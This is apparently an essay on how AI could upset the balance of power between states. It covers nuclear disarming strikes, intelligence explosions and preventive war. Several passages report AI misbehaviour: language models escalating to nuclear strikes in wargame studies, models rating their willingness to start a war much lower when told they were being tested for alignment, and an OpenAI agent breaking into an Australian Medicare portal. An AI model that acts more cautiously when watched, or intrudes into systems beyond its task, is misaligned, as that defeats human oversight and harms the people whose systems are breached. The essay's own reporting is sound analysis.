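Americans who talk of a race usually have China in mind. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Its published plans fit that view. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet issued in August 2025, is mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. It aims for a penetration rate of over 90% for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030, and it sets no date for superintelligence.

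Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence as the final goal. He also promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) that Alibaba had already budgeted for AI and cloud computing. Chinese models are also close behind the leaders. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months.

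None of this settles what the Chinese government wants, because a company's goal isn't a state's goal and a government wouldn't put a secret project in a published plan. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, use spies to collect the results, and count on using the technology better than the Americans do. China would then be competing hard for the power that AI brings without racing to invent it. Rendall and colleagues worry that the United States, believing it is already in a race, could provoke one.

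### Disarming a nuclear state

On the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, described three ways to prevent nuclear retaliation. An attacker could destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build defences good enough to stop whatever was left.

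Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes on nuclear powers have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the surface wake of a moving submarine. In clear weather, satellites with lasers could detect submarines down to about 200 metres, and underwater drones could then follow them. The same radar satellites could find the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that were still launched.

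Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making such equipment by a factor of ten, mainly by doing the work of engineers and administrators. A country with weaker AI would still pay the old prices and couldn't afford to keep up. He also thinks leaders would be less reluctant to strike, because very accurate missiles can destroy a silo with a small warhead, which might reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands.

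Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that autonomous weapons might attack command posts, and the nuclear weapons themselves, especially quickly.

The tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's evidence. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend between about half and 70% of their money on research and overheads. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching rockets by roughly 70 to 80%. Some of that may be possible. Pimpale points out that a device that detects which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may be worth only a few thousand. But people would still have to make the parts and weld the rockets, and he does not count on better robots.

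Missile defence needs an even larger saving. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the cost of the interceptor that stops it a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the two equally expensive. Interceptors in low orbit also spend most of their time out of reach of any given launch site. If one in fifty were within reach at any moment, each extra missile fired from the site at the same time would require fifty extra interceptors, which would cost $5 million even at $100,000 each.

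Submarines are probably the hardest target. Winter-Levy says an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. A country can also confuse searchers by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. But from the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean.

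An attacker has to find every submarine, since one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would destroy all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the harm from retaliation would be a hundred times the gain from a successful strike, the attacker would need to be more than 99% sure of destroying all ten, or about 99.9% sure of each. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent. A method that finds one submarine may well find the rest, but a single unnoticed fault in it could let them all escape.

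### Fearon's reply

The political scientist James Fearon, whose chapter in the RAND volume is the fullest reply to such arguments, doubts that anybody could know the odds of a disarming strike succeeding. He thinks no AI, however clever, could estimate them reliably, because the information it would need doesn't exist. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day, but a disarming strike would happen once, with no realistic rehearsal, and would need thousands of machines and people to act at the right moment. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

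Fearon also lists ways the threatened country could respond. It could choose routes by tossing coins, whose results no outside observer could predict, however intelligent. It could disconnect its weapons from other computers and send orders in codes printed on paper. It could hide submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine-hunters can't reach them. A perfect missile shield would encourage countries to deliver bombs by other means, such as smuggling them in as criminals do with drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop, apparently in part because it worries about American defences.

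Fearon thinks AI gives a country little hope of conquering a rival that can retaliate. He compares ordinary war to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one no matter how much either wants to win. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

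This seems right about the next few years, but it depends on the threatened country having time to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first of the new American missile submarines, which shipbuilders formally began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. If AI greatly sped up science, a rival might find a weakness in such a submarine years before anyone could replace it. Fearon's cheaper suggestions, such as decoys and paper codes, would take much less time. The attacker would also need time, since it would have to launch thousands of satellites in full view of the country it meant to disarm.

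Superintelligence might also do something nobody has thought of. Fearon concedes that his argument would fail if AI could control the minds of enemy commanders, but he replies that if we may imagine any power at all, we can say nothing useful about policy. Rendall and colleagues object that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm them to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their objection is a good reason to be uncertain about the long run, but not much of a reason to expect a disarming strike by any particular date.

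Fearon's reply is also limited to states with nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI could help a country take territory from a non-nuclear state, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where an enemy with good sensors can see and hit them.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might also get ahead without attacking anyone. For the last century or two, economies have mostly grown exponentially, so a country eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. Davidson argues that AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so that growth kept getting faster. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect such an acceleration.

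He illustrates it with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), in which *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* determines how fast output grows. If two countries follow this formula with the same *k* and one starts twice as large, the larger country's output becomes infinite when the smaller country's has only doubled. Real output can't become infinite, so the formula must fail at some point, but the larger country could be far ahead by then.

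Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow together as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and he thinks AI could give the United States that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States would then have to make many things it now buys abroad. Even if that temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, the United States would keep its lead.

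Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that other countries can copy the leader. The leading country has to make discoveries, while the others can buy, steal or reverse-engineer the results, as China and Japan did when they were catching up in the twentieth century. He expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad. An American AI might then teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but that would make the country poorer in the short run and send customers to Chinese companies.

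The British precedent supports the objection. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Some workers and machinery still got out, and Belgium, Germany and the United States industrialised anyway.

A bloc might have a better chance of decisive victory than a single country. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, and they restrict the AI chips that China can buy. Coalitions kept any one state from dominating Europe in Hobbes's time and afterwards, but in this case a coalition would end parity. Davidson considers whether the bloc's members would be afraid to start, because if 51 equal partners out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology might hold the bloc together.

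Davidson also thinks a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim the resources of space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. It is unclear whether other countries would allow this, and he deliberately leaves military responses out of his analysis.

Large differences in economic output matter a good deal for parity. A nuclear-armed country with 5% of the world's output would still be too dangerous to invade, for the reasons Fearon gives. But a country with the other 95% could afford Pimpale's satellites and interceptors even if AI never made them cheaper. Economic dominance could therefore eventually let a country buy a decisive strategic advantage, though it would not provide one immediately.

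### AI research that feeds on itself

Both of these routes are easier for a state whose lead in AI keeps growing. A lead might grow this way if, as the mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965, a machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and so on. He called this an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, chip design and chip production. Better software comes quickest because it only requires training a new model, whereas making more chips may require a new factory.

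Whether this would make a short lead decisive depends on how AI's ability grows. If it doubles at regular intervals, a rival three months behind always trails by the same factor, but if each doubling takes less time than the last, that factor keeps growing.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes a simple model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AIs that do research work at the speed of their computers, and their work doubles that speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, at which point the leader would be infinitely far ahead of a rival who was a week behind.

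Many economic models use the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kAʳ*, where *A* is AI's ability. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is even slightly more than 1, *A* becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord points out that these models treat improvement as continuous, when in fact it comes in steps, because each new AI has to be trained before it can help make the next. He calls the duration of a step the generation time. However large the steps are, *A* can only become infinite by a definite date if infinitely many of them happen before then. The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero fast enough for all the steps together to take a finite time.

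Ord thinks generation times almost certainly can't shrink that far. If no doubling in Solomonoff's model could take less than a month, growth would settle at one doubling a month. That would be extremely fast, but the gap between the leader and a rival three months behind would stay at a factor of eight. Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would speed up for a while, continue at a steady but much faster rate, and finally level off. He told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he warns that faster AI research would make it more likely that a leader only a few months ahead takes everything.

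In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

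Both statements may be true. Improvements get harder to find as a field matures, so a lab could need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. Kavukcuoglu would then be right that AI contributed a lot, and the index would still rise steadily. The October report is better evidence about acceleration because it rests on measurements over time rather than a remark in an interview. But it can't rule out later acceleration. Ord proves that, without strong assumptions, nobody can tell from a limited stretch of growth whether it will later explode.

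### How large the present leads are

Kinniment and colleagues, who test AI systems at METR, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. An AI's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks on which the AI succeeds in 50% of attempts. If two models are on the same trend and one is *m* months ahead, its time horizon is 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long.

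Raschka's figure of three months therefore corresponds to a factor of about 1.8. The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The midpoint of that range, 6.5 months, gives a factor of about 3.5. The table also shows what the same leads would amount to if AI progress were faster.

| Lead | At the present pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
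|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | about 320 |
| 6.5 months | 3.5 | 12 | about 270,000 |

The last column can't be taken literally. If the follower could manage tasks of 27 hours, a factor of 270,000 would mean the leader could do tasks that take a person more than three thousand working years. Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would only show perfect reliability at the kinds of task on the test. But the table does show that a lead of a few months could come to matter much more without getting longer. Many AI researchers also consider a tenfold acceleration plausible. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the researchers gave at least even odds to something like it within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

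Raschka and Epoch AI compared models whose weights anyone can download with models that companies keep closed. Neither measured a gap between countries. By Raschka's calculation, the best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, and about three months further back than the Chinese one. That difference doesn't show that China is more powerful than the United States. Either country may also have better models that it hasn't released.

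The lag is also hard to convert into a difference in power. Raschka estimated it from general benchmark scores and Epoch AI from tests of cyber skills, but the doubling time comes from METR's tasks, which are mostly software, so the factors of 1.8 and 3.5 mix different scales. A state's power also depends on how many copies of a model its chips and electricity can run, so a country with slightly worse AI but far more computers might be stronger. It depends, too, on whether the state's army and factories use the models well.

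### Theft, copying and slow deployment

Spies have shortened technological leads before. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed the design of the Nagasaki bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Stealing an AI model could be easier in one respect, because a model is a file. A thief would need computers to run it but wouldn't have to repeat the training.

Rivals can often copy an advance in AI without stealing anything. Davidson recalls that OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024 with a graph showing that the model did better when it had longer to think. That hint alone made similar models much easier to build. When a company sells access to its AI, rivals can also collect the answers and train their own models on them.

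A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay expects leaks to stop once AI replaces human researchers, because there would be nobody left to bribe and a more advanced AI would be good at keeping hackers out. The commenter concludes that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. An end to leaks is plausible for secrets that stay inside a data centre, but much less so for robots and chips, which customers can take apart. A country that refused to sell anything would give up much of the wealth that was supposed to make it dominant.

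Deployment slows everyone down, including the leader. Fearon observes that a brilliant idea for a weapon is of little use until factories make the weapon and soldiers learn to use it, which involves thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Davidson estimates that just after AGI the stock of machines and buildings would take about a year to double, though he now thinks very advanced AI might make this quicker. At one doubling a year, a 6.5-month lead would give the leader about 1.5 times as many machines and buildings, compared with a 3.5-fold advantage in time horizons.

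### How far AI threatens parity

Current leads in AI are too short to upset parity between the nuclear powers. A government three or even seven months ahead can't build a fleet of submarine-hunting drones before its rivals catch up, and they would see its satellites being launched. To be decisive, a lead would have to last longer than its rivals need to protect their weapons. Decoys and better codes might take a year or two, while new submarines take more than a decade.

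If AI makes decisive victory possible, it will most likely do so by accelerating research. If all research became ten times faster, a lead of 6.5 months would equal more than five years of progress at the present pace. A rival could then find its submarines obsolete before it knew what to build instead. The leader would also need factories fast enough to turn its discoveries into weapons in that time, and there is much less evidence that AI will speed up manufacturing than software development. A bloc could also gain such an advantage slowly, by keeping its technology to itself for many years.

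By Hobbes's test, an advantage matters if it is conspicuous enough to tempt someone to attack, which depends on what rulers believe. A president who wrongly trusted an AI's list of enemy submarine positions would be as dangerous as one whose list was correct, and perhaps more so, because the submarines missing from it would retaliate.

States without nuclear weapons have the most to fear from a smaller lead in AI, because they can't threaten to destroy an invader's cities. A neighbour with better drones and targeting might defeat them long before anybody could disarm China or the United States. Like the small kingdoms of Hobbes's Europe, they would need a strong ally, but theirs would have to be willing to risk nuclear war for them.

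## AI and the time states have to avoid war, 2018 to 2026

A king of Hobbes's day who saw a neighbour growing stronger could send spies, repair his forts, save money and look for allies before deciding whether to fight, and the danger might pass in the meantime. AI could take that time away by shifting power between states so quickly that a ruler saw no prospect of catching up, or by speeding up a crisis so much that nobody could think before acting. Either could lead to war without the other. A shift in power that took a year could still provoke a war, and a false warning of missiles could start one within minutes between states whose power hadn't changed.

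### Attacking a rival before it is too strong

A state starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to be stronger later. This is the anticipation Hobbes described, applied to a danger that doesn't exist yet. Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why bargaining may not prevent it. The state that expects to fall behind wants a promise that its rival won't exploit its future strength, and the rival would gladly give one to avoid an attack, but nobody can hold the rival to the promise once it is strong. Hobbes made the same objection to covenants that no power can enforce.

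A rough formula shows how much risk a ruler in this position might run. Suppose he thinks there is a probability *b* that the rival will gain a decisive advantage and use it against him, at a cost of *L*. An attack on the rival's AI programme would prevent this with probability *s*, but it has a probability *e* of starting a nuclear war that costs *N*. If we ignore smaller costs, attacking seems worthwhile when

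*b* × *s* × *L* > *e* × *N*

A ruler who considers defeat as bad as nuclear war, and who puts *b* at 50% and *s* at 40%, would accept any risk of nuclear war below 20%. If he thinks defeat is only a tenth as bad, he would accept only a risk below 2%. All these numbers are the ruler's own estimates, so he may attack to prevent an advantage that his rival would never have gained.

*L* can differ between a ruler and his subjects. Hobbes thought a sovereign could die by foreign war while his subjects lived on under the victor. For a ruler, defeat may well be as bad as nuclear war, but many of his subjects would much rather change governments than have their cities destroyed. A man who strikes first in the state of nature risks his own life, whereas a ruler can risk millions of other people's lives to prevent a defeat that most of them would have survived.

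Katzke and Futerman apply this logic to an American race for superintelligence. They think such a race invites an attack unless rivals fail to see why superintelligence matters, the project stays secret, or rivals believe they can win the race themselves. An attack would have to come before the project succeeded. It might be limited, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons used against data centres and chip factories. The attacker would hope that the United States wouldn't risk all-out war in reply. Katzke and Futerman also point out that Americans have given their rivals reasons to worry. In 2024 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

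States have attacked rivals' weapons programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials also discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before it had produced a bomb, but decided against it.

### Why an attack on an AI programme is unlikely for now

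*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate AI. Burdette and Demelash (2025) are more sceptical in their RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. That makes sense, because a state that already had AGI would know that it worked and might hope to use it in the attack, while a state trying to stop a rival's project would have to act on a forecast.

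Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in the RAND analysis: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be quick and the first state's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind can still expect to catch up.

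An attack would probably not work well. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know exactly how far the other had progressed, and there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They add that most policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

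The last of these reasons, disbelief, is getting weaker as AI improves and more politicians talk about winning a race, but the others don't depend on it. Rendall and colleagues do think a government might run a serious risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about what AGI will do may make the pressure to act especially strong, but may also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure.

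Data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Striking a data centre in Virginia would be far more dangerous, because the United States, unlike the Emirates and Bahrain, has nuclear weapons.

The passages Clark quotes recommend spreading AI work across several well-protected data centres, so that no small set of targets is worth attacking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. Protected data centres would serve some of the same purpose as Hobbes's forts. A rival that can't destroy a programme quickly has less reason to try, and the programme's owner has less reason to panic.

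### Taiwan's chip factories

China may be able to slow American AI through Taiwan, without attacking American territory. Taiwan's factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its own. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. American limits on chip sales may add to the danger, because China has less to lose from the destruction of factories whose best chips it can't buy.

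But an attack on Taiwan would be a poor way to stop a rival that had nearly finished building superintelligence. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, so losing Taiwan's chip factories would slow American AI over the following years rather than halt it within weeks. China would also risk war with the United States.

AI may not be the cause if a war comes. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that conflict has a decent chance of starting before either government takes AGI seriously. China has been building invasion barges and practising landings with civilian ferries. It wanted Taiwan long before anyone thought about AI chips.

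Leaders might also misjudge how much such a war would harm them. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which most players didn't know how much the world's chip makers depend on one another, or how long it would take to replace Taiwan's output.

### Minutes in a crisis

President Kennedy learned on a Tuesday in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, and he announced a naval blockade the following Monday. On the first day most of his advisers favoured air strikes. They had almost a week to reconsider, because the missiles weren't ready and the Soviets didn't know the Americans had seen them.

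A ruler who thinks missiles are already on the way has only minutes to decide what to do, and AI could increase or reduce that time. Suppose the missiles take thirty minutes to arrive and analysts need ten to judge whether the warning is real. Software that did the job in two would give the ruler eight more minutes to think. Automated targeting reduces the time available because it helps the enemy find and hit targets sooner. If software can spot a truck carrying a missile soon after it stops, the truck's owner has a reason to fire the missile early.

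Cyberattacks leave even less time, because an intrusion may give no warning. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. They also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree about which was stronger and both expect to win.

As decisions get faster, rulers may be tempted to leave more of them to machines. The Soviet Union built a system, nicknamed the "dead hand", to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, although it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal to weak states that are losing ground. Yet such a system can also give a ruler time, because if he is sure his forces will retaliate even after his death, he needn't launch at the first alarm.

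### Language models as national leaders

Some researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would handle such decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* summarises an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues from 2024, in which five models, including GPT-4, played military and diplomatic decision-makers and another model worked out the consequences. The available actions ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly and with little warning, and most resorted to violent or nuclear attacks on rare occasions.

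In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

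At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games with no stated time limit and lost all of those games against the other models, but when there was a deadline it always used them and won three-quarters of the time. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two. But the pattern is what one would expect from the condition of time to respond, since a player who can't wait has fewer alternatives to force.

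All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulation. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, which a simulated accident then escalated to all-out war.

Payne also reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. This is weaker evidence about preventive war than it seems, because the models were partly repeating an assumption that Payne had given them. The instructions told the players that the opportunity might not come again, and one model cited that line as its reason to attack.

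Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much milder results. They wrote 151 scenarios, put real countries in them, and asked eight models each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them more often, in 8 to 22% of answers depending on the model.

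Some of the gap between these studies arises because a small chance of nuclear use at each choice adds up over a game. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 choices across both players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. That is still only half the rate Payne found. The rest of the gap may come from the models he used, opponents provoking each other, or the fact that every game had a winner.

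The answers in the benchmark were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% of the questions the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear options about three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference isn't necessarily bias, since some countries do threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

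Small changes in wording can matter just as much. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent couldn't retaliate. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent made launching the surest way to win and told the models that their leaders expected victory, which makes the high rates less surprising.

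Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war. The average rating was about 21 out of 100, but it fell to about 7 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. A model that looks cautious in a safety test may therefore be less cautious in use.

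### Human players and real governments

People seem to have been more careful than AI models in similar games. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of American government wargames from the Cold War and found that the officials and officers who played were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed.

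RAND has also had people work through imagined crises on the way to AGI, to learn how the United States should prepare for them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants faced an acute threat to American security or the American economy, and someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion.

These games cannot show how often real governments would go to war. Their players cannot die or lose office. Real leaders have allies, generals and cabinets who disagree with them, and they can telephone the other side or delay. No government is known to have let a language model decide on war. The experiments are more useful as a warning about relying on a model's advice. An official who asked a model only once might have received the opposite recommendation from the same model a minute later.

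### Who may order a launch

By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together in 2024. Russia reported in 2026 that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*.

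On 4 December 2026, seventy-five countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep those weapons under human control, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

These pledges are easy to make because they cover only the last step. A president may be the only person who can order a launch but still depend on software for the warning, the estimate of what is coming and the list of possible responses. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but "woefully insufficient". Petrov could doubt the satellite alarm in 1983 because he knew the system was new and five missiles would be an odd first strike. An officer who saw only a probability of attack would have fewer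 grounds for doubt.

The pledges are also hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can find a piece of software. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses the possibility that AI will become better than people at judging warnings. If it does, the pledges may become harder to defend, because a government would have to explain why it still relied on human judgment.

### A breach that no government ordered

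In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

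Australia and the United States are close allies, so nobody was likely to mistake the breach for an act of war. But suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese officials might trace the intrusion to American computers within hours and conclude that the American government was preparing an attack, when that government might know nothing about it. Even an honest denial would be hard to believe, since a government that had ordered the intrusion would deny it too.

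Hobbes could attribute an armed act across a border to a sovereign, or to rebels and robbers whom a sovereign could disown and punish. An AI agent can cross a border while its owner believes it is doing routine work. Similarly, in Payne's simulated accidents, the victim sees the act but can't tell whether anybody intended it. If a company takes three months to tell a foreign government what happened, that government has to guess in the meantime.

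### How AI could give rulers more time

AI might also make war less likely. Sarah Kreps argues, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between states more stable. Rendall and colleagues mention several ways this might happen. AI could help monitor arms control agreements, and it might be less prone than people to the emotions and errors of judgement that lead to wars. It might also let states make promises they couldn't later break, which would remove the main reason for preventive war. This last possibility is the most valuable, but also the most speculative, because each state would have to trust the AI that enforced the promise.

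Better warning systems are more realistic. Software that compared satellite and radar data might have caught the errors of 1979 and 1983 sooner. But improving a warning system has an awkward side effect. The table shows the chance that an alarm is real, assuming the system always detects a real attack and sometimes raises a false alarm.

| Chance of an attack that day | One false alarm in 27 years | One false alarm in 270 years |
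|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (ordinary day) | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in a thousand (severe crisis) | 91% | 99% |

On an ordinary day, an alarm is probably false even with the better system, so the ruler should wait. In a severe crisis, an alarm from either system is probably real. The better system gives far fewer false alarms, which is a large gain, but people will be more inclined to believe any it gives during a crisis. Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train an AI on, so they can't be sure how well it would recognise one.

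There is less evidence so far that AI would improve judgement. Payne suggested in 2018 that an AI which assumed everyone acts rationally might have made mistakes in the Cuban crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. In his later experiment, the models often identified that an opponent might be about to strike but still predicted restraint. People make this mistake too, and an AI adviser that pointed it out could be useful, provided the person it advised had time to ask a follow-up question.

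### Whether rulers still have time to respond

At the current pace of AI progress, rulers have time to respond to a shift in power. The leading countries are months apart in AI, ideas leak, and new weapons take years to build. A leader could still start a war before power shifts if convinced that a rival was about to win everything. This risk is low today but will probably grow if AI research speeds up or if governments keep describing the contest as one that somebody must win.

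Long before AI, missiles had cut a ruler's time to respond in a nuclear crisis to minutes. Those minutes matter less to a country like the United States, whose submarines could still retaliate after an attack. AI would do the most harm here if it led governments to doubt that their weapons would survive, or to believe that only a machine could react in time.

North Korea is in a worse position. Most of its weapons are on land, where an enemy might find and destroy them, so its government has strong reasons to fire early in a crisis. It hasn't promised to leave that decision to a human.

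## AI, extinction and the restraint of fear, 2023 to 2026

Hobbes thought subjects could survive their sovereign's defeat because they could submit to the victor and go back to work. This requires that some of them still be alive and that the victor be willing to rule them. AI could prevent this in two ways. It could help small states or private groups make weapons that kill whole populations, so that the weak could again kill the strong. Or a state could build superintelligence first and then lose control of it, and its own subjects would die along with the enemy's.

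### Weapons for the weak

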